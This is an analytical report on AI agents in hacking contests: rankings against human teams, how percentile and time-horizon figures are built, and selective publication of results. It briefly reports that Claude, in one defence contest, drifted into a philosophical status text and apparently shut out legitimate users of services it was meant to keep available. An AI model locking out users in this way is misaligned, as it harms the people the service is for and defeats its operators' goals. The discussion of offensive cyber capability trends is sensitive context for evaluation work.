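One server in the regional contest showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. A person would have recognised the joke and closed the program. In a terminal, such an animation consists of text characters that the computer keeps redrawing, and each time Claude logged in, this text immediately filled its context window. Software then summarised the contents and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it had been trying to log on to a server. Claude never got into that machine.

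The harness contributed to this failure as much as the model did. If it had cut off long outputs, Claude would have seen a few fish and carried on. But the old InterCode-CTF harness did cut off long outputs, and its limits were too tight for ordinary puzzles. A designer has to choose a limit without knowing what the target will print.

The stranger breakdown came in the qualifier. After a series of summaries, Claude stopped defending the network and wrote a text that it headed a philosophical security status. It described each machine on the network in the vocabulary of Heidegger, Kant and Nietzsche, listed the web server as down and the payment system as closed, and concluded that "Inaccessibility is the highest form of defense". It ended with a small program that would have run for ever and done nothing. If the list was accurate, Claude had been shutting out legitimate users as well as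 attackers, although the contest requires teams to keep their services available.

Anthropic does not fully understand this behaviour. It compares it to an "identity crisis" that Claude had while running a small business for about a month, and to a drift into spiritual language when two copies of Claude talked to each other at length. All three cases involved very long stretches of text, mostly written by the model itself. Evaluations that limit a model to 15 steps, as the original Cybench harness did, are too short to show this behaviour.

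Claude's conditions were also easier than the students' in some respects. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. In the regional, the students had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude did not, because reproducing that part of the set-up for it wasn't feasible. However, the outdated tool and the restriction to a terminal put Claude at a disadvantage. The net effect of these differences can't be calculated, so its placings of tenth out of 28 and sixth out of nine only roughly indicate how it compared with the student teams. The claim that its services held up better is hard to assess without knowing how hard the attackers tried in the regional.

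### The same contests with newer models

The results above come from models of the first half of 2025, whose versions Anthropic does not name, and open contests have changed a great deal since. Later in 2025, GPT-5 solved challenges in three of them with almost no harness. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by OtterSec, a security firm worried about the future of these events, describes the 2025 DEF CON CTF as an early warning and reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has narrowed in every tier of contest. This evidence is indirect, since teams could converge for other reasons, but it suggests that weaker teams now have help with puzzles that used to separate them from the best.

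It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has entered a newer model in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. 이's *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*, a South Korean report on the 2026 DEF CON CTF, mentions no entry by any of the three. New organisers took over the DEF CON contest in 2026. In the May qualifier, which drew 686 teams, they restricted solving by AI alone and penalised it in the scoring, so an autonomous agent would have started with a handicap and its rank could not have been compared with Claude's zero in 2025. The organisers allowed AI without limits in the final, an attack-defence contest among the 12 teams that had qualified.

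### Codegate 2026

The clearest recent result for an AI agent against expert human teams comes from the Codegate final, held in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026. *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026) reports that 3,333 people from 88 countries entered the online qualifier. Twenty teams from eight countries reached the general final, and 20 individuals reached the junior final, for people under 19. KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, and the Codegate Security Forum jointly built an "AI hacker" that joined the final as an invited guest.

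김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports, citing the forum, that the AI hacker came 18th in the general division and second in the junior one. Its results did not affect the prizes. The general division had 21 entrants including the AI, which finished ahead of three teams that had earned their places in an international qualifier. The AI did not have to qualify. Juniors competed alone for 12 hours, while teams in the general division had 24 hours. The two results show how much a rank depends on the field. Claude had similarly placed near the top at PicoCTF and near the bottom at the expert contests.

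The AI hacker's rank also changed a good deal during the day. According to 김's report from the hall, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026), it was 18th with 750 points at 11:00, an hour after the start. By 14:00 it was seventh, and an employee of the organising company said it had briefly been higher. It finished 18th.

Two features of the contest make the intermediate ranks unreliable. Many teams had solved challenges but wanted to check their answers before submitting them, and one team had submitted nothing by 14:00. The contest also used dynamic scoring, in which a challenge is worth less as more teams solve it. Under the usual form of this rule, the value drops for earlier solvers too. If an agent is the first to solve a 500-point challenge and 15 other teams then solve it, bringing its value down to 100, the agent loses 400 points. An entrant that quickly solves the challenges everyone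 will eventually solve therefore ranks high in the afternoon and drops in rank by the next morning. That would explain the AI hacker's fall, although nobody has published the list of challenges it solved.

김 writes that the system analysed the problems, planned its strategy and looked for flaws without human intervention. This description comes from the builders, and the organisers published no logs that could confirm it. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) also calls the system autonomous and adds that it worked on repairs while searching for flaws. That detail needs better support, because the Korean accounts describe ordinary flag-based scoring with no reward for repairs, and the newspaper says it used generative AI to help produce the article.

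유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports the verdict that the AI hacker still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But the article's subheading credits the win to combining several AI models. If so, the AI hacker lost to people who were using AI themselves, and its 18th place is weak evidence of how it would have done against people working unaided. Without knowing its underlying model or number of solves, outsiders also can't tell whether the weakness lay in the model, the harness or the budget.

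### Tenzai's top 1% on six platforms

In March 2026, six months before it led a HackerOne ranking, Tenzai announced that its agent was the first autonomous system to rank in the top 1% of global hacking competitions. The company named six competitions: websec.fr, dreamhack.io, websec.co.il, hack.arrrg.de, pwnable.tw and Agent Breaker, a game by the security company Lakera in which players write prompts to trick AI applications.

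The six "competitions" that Tenzai entered appear to be practice sites that stay open all year, rather than timed events like those that Claude entered. Sites such as pwnable.tw and websec.fr keep puzzles online, let anyone register at any time and rank players by their total points so far. Tenzai gives no start or end date for any of the six, and its announcement also calls them "platforms". SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) likewise describes them as sites that host challenges. Dreamhack also runs timed contests, but Tenzai does not claim to have taken part in one.

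The main advantage of a live contest is that its puzzles are unseen. On a permanently open site, players have had plenty of time to write up solutions. Tenzai answers that many of the competitions have gated write-ups, which a site typically shows only to players who have solved the challenge, and concludes that the answers are almost certainly absent from public training data. SecurityBrief UK reports only that a portion of the challenges had gated write-ups, which leaves the others open to contamination. Gating also cannot stop a player from posting a solution on a personal blog. Tenzai does not say in its announcement whether the agent could search the web during its runs. By the definitions that apply to Cybench and NYU CTF Bench, these sites are close to static suites that also rank human players.

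That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because everyone who ever registered and scored on an open site stays on its list. Someone who solved two beginner's puzzles years ago and never returned would count as a rival the agent has beaten. Even in PicoCTF, which lasts only 11 days, 38% of the registered teams solved nothing. Tenzai quotes its chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, as saying that the agent outperforms "more than 125,000 human experts", but the figure is a count of participants, and the announcement does not show how many of them were experts. People who use more than one of the sites may also be counted more than once.

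The agent's actual places are more informative. According to Griffin (2026), in *This startups AI beat 99% of humans*, it reached the top 100 in most of the six and came first in none. Tenzai is right that a place in the top 100 on a site with tens of thousands of accounts usually requires solving puzzles that few people finish. However, speed has little effect on the rankings. A player who collects the same points in a month or in five years ranks about the same, while an agent can work through the whole board in one go. The result is reasonable evidence that Tenzai's agent can solve hard web and software puzzles given enough attempts, but poor evidence of how it would rank in a timed contest against the people above and below it on those lists.

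Tenzai's claim to be first also depends on how it describes earlier work. Its announcement credits AI tools with previous success in bug bounties and "student-level hacking challenges", and Griffin calls the contests that Claude entered student competitions, less challenging than those Tenzai entered. That description fits PicoCTF and the CCDC events, but Claude also entered PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest hacking contests, and failed at both. Omitting them wrongly suggests that Claude had never tried a difficult contest.

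### What the Tenzai runs cost

Griffin and the Vietnamese outlet PLO both report a cost of about $5,000 for all six platforms. The two reports are not independent, since both rely on statements by Tenzai, and PLO quotes Gurvich from an interview with Forbes. Online summaries also give a very different figure, an average of $12.92 per competition, and a completion time of about two hours.

Six competitions at $12.92 each would cost $77.52, not $5,000, so the two figures cannot both be right as stated. They would agree if $12.92 were the average for a single challenge, because $5,000 would then pay for about 387 attempts, a believable number for six sites with large collections of puzzles. Two hours is also a more plausible length for one hard challenge than for a whole site. Alternatively, the lower figure may cover only successful runs, while the higher one includes failures. Both explanations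 are guesses because Tenzai's announcement has no cost figures, and $5,000 is the safer number to quote for the whole exercise.

Both figures probably leave out the cost of building the agent, for which Tenzai adapted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone reproducing the result from scratch would have to pay for that work too.

### Choosing what to publish

Companies can drop the qualifications from a result when they reuse it. In the March announcement, Gurvich also says that a small group of exceptional hackers still outperforms current AI systems. On Amazon's software marketplace, Tenzai describes the agent as "better than 99% of the people you'd hire to test your applications". The original comparison was with everyone registered on a practice site, and Tenzai extends it to paid professionals without any new evidence.

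Readers can correct for an exaggerated claim if they know how the developer obtained the number, but they can do much less about unpublished results. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of finishing in the top tenth of any contest, its chance of at least one such finish in seven independent contests is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. A developer who reported only the best of the seven would usually have a top-tenth finish to announce, even though the agent finishes outside the top tenth four times out of five on average.

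Anthropic's seven entries show the effect of selective publication. Had the company published only its results from PicoCTF, AI vs. Humans and the first hour at Airbnb, readers would have seen a place in the top 3%, 19 of 20 challenges solved and fourth place among technology companies. The full results, which include two zeros and a sixth place out of nine, give a very different picture. By publishing them, along with the episodes involving the fish and the philosophy, Anthropic gave a more useful account than most entrants do. But it was under no obligation to do so, since it had entered the contests "quietly", in its own word, and released the results together in August, when it knew all of them.

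Public scoreboards do not prevent this, because they list team names and only the entrant may know which team was an AI. Palisade's results list what was apparently Claude only as "FCT". If Anthropic had kept silent, outsiders would have seen a rank without knowing whose it was, and in a contest with no AI category they would not have known that an AI had played. The same problem affects smaller entrants. claw-stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that an AI team ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362. A reader could confirm the rank on the scoreboard, but could not learn from it how many other contests the team had entered, or how many people with similar agents did badly and wrote nothing.

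News reports are also selective. 박 and The Korea Times both present the AI hacker as an attraction at Codegate, but neither mentions that it came 18th.

The Codegate agent's result would nonetheless have been the hardest of these to hide. Its builders entered it openly as an AI agent and the scoreboard in the hall marked it in purple, so reporters could follow its rise to seventh place and would have noticed if its final rank had not been published. Other developers could easily do something similar by announcing their team names before a contest begins. This would reveal the contests they lost, but they could still enter only those they expected to do well in, which a developer can predict fairly well after trying its agent on similar puzzles.

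## Turning contest results into a comparison with people

CAI's 859th place in Cyber Apocalypse means little to a reader who doesn't know who else played. Evaluators therefore use contest results to compare agents with people, usually in one of two ways. A percentile rank gives an agent's position as a share of the field. A 50% time horizon gives the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Petrov and Volkov used both for CAI, writing that the best AI in the contest "outperforms 90% humans" and solves tasks that take people up to an hour. Both claims depend on which people they counted, and the second also depends on how they timed them.

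### Percentile rank

The scoreboard usually shows an agent's rank. It is harder to decide how many teams to count as competitors because, as at PicoCTF, many register and never solve anything.

| Entry | Place | Share of registered teams | Share of teams that solved at least one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | 5.0% of 403 | 12.7% of 158 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 10.6% of 8,129 | 21.5% of 3,994 |
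| Claude, PicoCTF | 297th | 2.8% of 10,460 | 4.5% of 6,533 |

Petrov and Volkov publish both counts for their contests, and Anthropic does so for PicoCTF, but they base their headline claims on registered teams. In Cyber Apocalypse, 4,135 of the 7,270 teams that finished below CAI had solved nothing, so most of the "90%" that CAI outperformed had no score.

The right number probably lies between the two counts. The comparison should include teams that opened a challenge and failed, because they lost to the agent, but not teams that signed up and never came back. Hack The Box could count the teams that tried, since it records when participants first open a challenge. Until somebody publishes that count, the fairest statement is that CAI finished between the top 11% and the top 22% of the teams that played. Even that field includes casual entrants, because a team that solved one puzzle on the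 first evening and left counts as much as one that played for five days.

For AI vs. Humans, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give another field size, 163 teams, close to Anthropic's 161. They list CAI's final place as 21st, alongside the sixth place it held three hours into the contest. Using only reported figures, a developer could describe this one run as a top-1.5% result (sixth of 403) or a top-13% result (21st of 163).

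Rank also mixes skill with speed. In AI vs. Humans, the teams with 19 solves took the 14 places from 20th (CAI) to 33rd (Imperturbable). Only speed separated them, so a team with 19 solves could finish anywhere from the top 12.7% to the top 20.9% of the scoring field. An evaluator who wants to know which puzzles an agent can solve would do better to report the whole tied range, "20th to 33rd", than a single place.

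The competitors in these rankings are teams, although Petrov and Volkov refer to "humans". Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, or a little over two per team. There is no agreed way to weigh an extra teammate against an extra copy of an agent. Scoreboards usually show neither the number of copies nor the cost of running them, so a percentile compares entrants' results without adjusting for the resources they used.

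### How the 50% time horizon works

A percentile depends on who entered a particular contest. A time horizon instead measures agents against human working time, so in principle evaluators can compare agents that never faced the same opponents. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of 170 software and research tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They then ran each AI agent on each task about eight times and recorded how often it succeeded.

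Kwa and colleagues rate a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts. For two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their times. If one took 30 minutes and the other two hours, the task is rated at one hour, whereas the ordinary average would be 75 minutes.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve:

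P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. If a task takes people exactly h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The same relationship is easier to calculate with as odds:

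P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. An agent tries 30 challenges at each of five lengths.

| Time people need | Solved, of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve each time the length doubles, so β is 1. They are even at one hour, so h is 60 minutes. The evaluator would get the same answer without the one-hour challenges, because the curve through the other four rows also crosses 50% at one hour. Real results never fit this neatly, so the fitted curve passes between the points.

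An agent with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people an hour. In the example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people 15 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so any error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor multiplies the horizon by that factor too. If the evaluator had recorded half the true time for every challenge, the success rates would be the same, but the horizon would come out at 30 minutes instead of an hour.

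A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against the common mistake of reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone. An agent might take ten minutes or ten hours to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

### Palisade's one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov applied the method to Cyber Apocalypse, where agents had left enough challenges unsolved to fit a curve. They used the human solve times that Hack The Box uses to estimate difficulty. These are measured from when a participant first opens a challenge, by downloading the files or starting the server that hosts it, until the participant submits the flag. Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% time horizon of about one hour.

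Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take people an hour or less, but "half the time" would have been accurate. If the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks also held here, agents would have an 80% success rate only on challenges that take people 10 to 15 minutes.

#### Counting only the people who succeeded

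Solving times are recorded only for entrants who solved the challenge. They leave out everyone who gave up or ran out of time, so they are shorter than a typical entrant would need. METR's data have the same problem. For the 97 tasks in its main suite, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They expect the bias to be worst for the longest tasks, which often fewer than half of the people completed, and to make models look weaker than they are.

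Kwa and colleagues left out people's failures because their pay scheme encouraged participants to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. When they calculated a horizon for people, counting failures as they do for models, it was only about 1.5 hours, although participants could be paid for up to eight hours on a task.

This bias is probably larger in contests, because the group of solvers changes from puzzle to puzzle. The median time describes an ordinary player on an easy puzzle, which nearly everyone may solve, but strong players on a hard one. Only about 14% of the human teams in AI vs. Humans solved the hardest puzzle. Two puzzles may therefore both have a recorded time of one hour, even if an ordinary player could solve one and would never finish the other. An agent that fails the harder one then appears to have failed a one-hour task, which lowers its horizon.

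#### Idle time on the clock

Hack The Box's clock keeps running while the player sleeps or works on something else. If a player opens a puzzle at eleven at night, goes to bed and solves it in 20 minutes the next morning, the recorded time may be nine hours. A team that downloads every file at the start of a five-day contest produces even longer times. A few such cases have little effect on the median, but it becomes misleading if most solvers of a hard puzzle took a break before finishing it.

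METR recorded the screens and audio of its professionals in a controlled environment, so its researchers could check how people spent their time. Contest organisers have no such record. Idle time makes tasks look longer, which raises the agent's horizon, while counting only the people who solved a task lowers it. Teammates working together on a puzzle also lower it, because they shorten the recorded time without reducing the total effort. Nobody has measured the size of these errors in Cyber Apocalypse, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

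#### Whose hour it is

The text and the main chart in Petrov and Volkov's paper describe different people. The hour in the text is for "a median CTF participant", but the human times in the chart come from the top 1% of registered human teams, about 80 teams. Perhaps Petrov and Volkov took the median time within that top group, but they do not explain the difference.

The choice of people to compare against changes what a contest result means. A puzzle that takes one of the best 80 teams an hour might take an ordinary player all day, if the player could solve it at all. Kwa and colleagues ran a small test of this effect, using repairs to their own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. Most of that gap came from the maintainers' knowledge of the code. No player has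 that kind of knowledge of a new CTF puzzle, so the gap between good and average players may be smaller.

Petrov and Volkov tested their choice by recalculating the horizon with different shares of the top teams as the experts. They report that the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude", so they could still differ by several times. One likely reason the estimates did not move further is that weaker teams solve few of the hard puzzles, so including those teams adds few new times for those puzzles. Using only the top teams does mean that each puzzle's time comes from players of similar skill, which reduces the problem of changing solvers.

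A separate estimate from the same year shows how much these choices can matter. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, a tenth of Palisade's figure. The models were probably not ten times worse, since the benchmarks differed and many of the human times were estimates based on first-solve times, which record how long the fastest team in a contest took. Peters agreed on the forum LessWrong that using first-solve times could explain much of why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. Peters called the work a rough research note, and the Palisade estimate comes from a short appendix to a paper on another subject.

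### Where cyber time horizons stand

The most careful recent figures for hacking tasks come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK institute AISI. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, if allowed 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

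AISI did not give precise horizons for two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because its tasks were too easy for them. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. When an agent almost never fails, evaluators cannot tell at what task length its success rate would start to fall, so the fitted horizon could be almost any large number. AISI keeps the token limit partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

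METR's figures for software have reached a similar limit. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite take people eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). As the suite saturates, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. Mythos, added in May 2026, was the last point on METR's chart of horizons, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

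Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against the times of ten professional security experts. It estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
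| Petrov and Volkov, 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse challenges | Solvers, from opening a challenge to submitting its flag | 50% | About 1 hour |
| Peters, 2025 | Five cyber benchmarks | Mostly estimates, many based on the fastest teams | 50% | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | Ten professional experts | 50% | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| AISI, 2026 | Its own self-contained cyber tasks | Experts timed on over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
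| METR, 2026 | Software tasks | Successful professionals, with some estimates | 50% | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Kwa and colleagues' ratio would convert AISI's 16 minutes to a 50% horizon of 1 to 1.6 hours, but that ratio comes from software tasks and 2025 models. Token budgets also differ. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, while AISI says that models in its simulated networks were still improving at 100 million.

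The growth rates agree much better than the horizons do. Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months, and Lyptus found 5.7 months since 2024. AISI estimated 4.7 months in February 2026, and it calculates 4.2 months from METR's software results. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust their trend more than the figure for any one model. But AISI's estimate was eight months as recently as November 2025. At that rate, horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year, compared with nearly sixfold at 4.7 months. A single contest like Cyber Apocalypse cannot provide a growth rate, and next year's event will have different puzzles and players.

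Equal multiples on the scale may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data and found that between about two and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how difficult a software task is for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's 16-minute figure and Peters's six-minute figure both fall in the two-to-30-minute range. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of hacking tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian's method would work on any contest that published each agent's results beside the human times.

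AISI's newest result, reported in December 2026, is that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, its simulation of a well-protected company network, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median running time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. All three figures are the models' own running times, and the result includes no human times for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, was faster, so a reader who mistook these figures for time horizons, where longer is better, would conclude that it was worse.

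To turn such a result into a horizon, AISI would have to time experts on the same network, and timing people on long tasks is expensive. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Contests can help because thousands of people attempt the same puzzles without an evaluator paying them by the hour. Organisers could improve the data by logging when players are active on a challenge and publishing the times of players who tried and failed. But most contests last only a few days, so they cannot time a task that would take an expert two weeks.

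## When the human teams use AI too

Percentile ranks and time horizons measure an agent against people, and they are hard to interpret if those people were using AI as well. A tester from Include Security recalls that almost half the players in the room at BSides San Francisco in 2025 had ChatGPT open, mostly to clear the easy challenges. A year later the top ten teams had automated everything, with software that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags. Teams solved most challenges within minutes of release, and every challenge was solved by at least 25 teams. The tester, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that they would have placed about 75th without AI in 2026.

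An agent as good as that tester would have dropped 70 places in a year without getting any worse. Its time horizon would also have shrunk, because horizons scale with how long humans take to solve tasks, and AI help shortens those times. A high rank against AI-assisted teams is still evidence of skill, because an agent that beats them would probably also beat most of them if they worked without AI. A low rank, like the AI hacker's at Codegate, is ambiguous because the opponents may have had better agents.

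### NeuroGrid's two separate fields

Hack The Box tried to keep a human baseline by separating human-only teams from teams with AI agents. In NeuroGrid, which ran for 72 hours from 20 to 23 November 2025, it set both groups the same 36 challenges in parallel events. The agents connected to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other software, and people could supervise them. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, dated March 2026, gives the results.

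| | Human-only teams | Teams with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 441 | 87 |
| Average share of challenges solved, among teams with a solve | 16% | 27% |
| Best team | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that the AI side's solve rate was 3.2 times higher across all active teams. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the 36 ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anybody solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one. The two ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5, although the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. A rough check of the table using challenges solved per team gives a ratio of about 2.7, because the average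 AI team solved about 20% of the challenges and the average human team about 7%, counting active teams that solved nothing.

The advantage shrank as Hack The Box restricted both sides to stronger teams, from 2.84 among the top quarter to 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps weaker players most. But the human field probably contained more casual entrants, which would produce the same pattern. An AI team had to set up and connect an agent before playing, whereas anyone could sign up for the human event, where 517 of the 958 active teams solved nothing. The top-5% comparison leaves out the casual entrants, but it seems to include only about six AI teams and 48 human ones.

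Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. Both sides faced the same challenges, but teams chose which side to join. The organisers would have had to assign teams at random to separate the effect of AI from the effect of who chose to use it.

Nor does the report describe any check that the human-only teams worked without AI. The platform lets organisers switch off the agents' connection, and Hack The Box leaves it off by default, but a player can still paste a challenge into a chatbot in another window. Secret AI use would make the measured advantage too small. If AI teams solve R times as many challenges as unaided people, and a share s of the "human-only" teams secretly do as well as the AI teams, the measured ratio is:

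R / (1 + s × (R − 1))

If a quarter of the human teams used AI, a true ratio of 2 would come out as 1.6. Hidden AI use therefore probably pushes the published ratios down, while self-selection probably pushes them up. Nobody knows the size of either effect.

Humans also helped on the AI side. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes a run that finished fifth with 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention". But 0ca encouraged agents that had given up to try another approach, and five of the solves came in a phase that 0ca labels "Human-in-the-Loop". 0ca also limited spending. A free model solved the first eight challenges, and 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more, two of them rated hard. The result probably understates what the same agents could have done with a bigger budget from the start.

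Comparing the two winners, 36 solves against 32, avoids the problem of casual entrants, but the human field was eight times as large, and the best of 958 teams will usually stand further above the average than the best of 120. Still, the top human team solved three challenges that no AI team did, two about corrupting a program's memory and one about blockchain software. If that team was using AI, it was doing more than running the kind of agent that entered the other event. Hack The Box attributes the agents' failures on hard challenges to a lack of creativity. 0ca says they have trouble with memory corruption because debugging tools print so much text that they fill the model's context window, as the animated aquarium did to Claude's.

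The speed figures are less reliable. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower across all solvers, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. The accounts agree only that the best AI teams were much faster.

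### The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box's yearly contest for company security teams ranks people and agents on one scoreboard. The 2026 edition ran for five days in May, with up to 30 players per team. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* compares that edition with the previous two.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve, counted from the start of the contest | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
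| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

In 2026, 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) describes the teams that brought AI agents as those that least needed help.

Hack The Box warns against concluding that agents made these teams better, and Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, repeats the warning. A team of 30 is more likely than a team of three both to include somebody who runs an agent and to score well. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, and together they earned 4.6% of all points. That share may greatly understate AI's contribution, because it covers only accounts that teams had designated as agents. If a player had Claude Code solve a challenge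 and then typed in the flag, the system would credit a person.

The three-year trend is no better as evidence of cause. The median solve came 737 minutes earlier in 2026 than in 2024, but 586 minutes of that drop had happened by 2025. The number of full completions barely changed in 2025, then rose fivefold in 2026. If agents were the main reason for both changes, we would expect them at about the same time. The size of the board, the mix of challenges and the teams also changed. Solve times are measured from the start of the contest, so the median also drops if organisers add easy challenges or more teams play only on the first day, even if nobody works faster.

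### A contest with the chats on record

Scoreboards don't show how people use AI, so researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, ran their own contest and recorded participants' conversations with it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 24-hour event, in which 95 people competed on campus. The 17 challenges, worth 7,700 points in total, were written for the event with help from a security firm. Most were slightly harder than usual for university level, and two or three were close to DEF CON difficulty.

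Forty-one players joined the study, most of them undergraduates, and seventeen had never entered a CTF. The players got access to CTFriend, a chat assistant built for the event. It offered three of Anthropic's models and a library of reference documents, but could not submit flags. Tang and colleagues collected 2,299 messages from 38 players and surveyed the participants before and after the event.

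Players used the assistant differently from how they had planned. Before the contest, 80% expected to work with it by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine solutions together with it. In the logs, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players usually ran it at once and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggested commands. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these players had become little more than a connection between the model and the computer, which an agent's harness provides faster.

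Players with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for less experienced players. Among players who knew little about CTFs but a lot about AI, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those who knew little about either solved at most one challenge. Weak players often resubmitted the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which seldom worked. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early on to collect the easy points, then broke the harder ones into smaller pieces. Weaker teams gave the assistant larger and vaguer tasks as time went on.

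These patterns come from small groups that rated their own expertise, and one researcher classified all the chats. The study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how many points the assistant added. It shows that an "AI-augmented team" can mean an expert who steers a model with precise observations or a beginner who copies and pastes. The participants' faith in AI dropped during the event, and 44% said afterwards that they still planned to use it for security work.

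### Agents on the same new challenges

Tang and colleagues also gave the 17 challenges to four autonomous agents, each tested with the three models the players had. One was a proprietary agent that had placed near the top of NeuroGrid. Each combination of agent and model had up to three attempts per challenge, with a rising spending limit.

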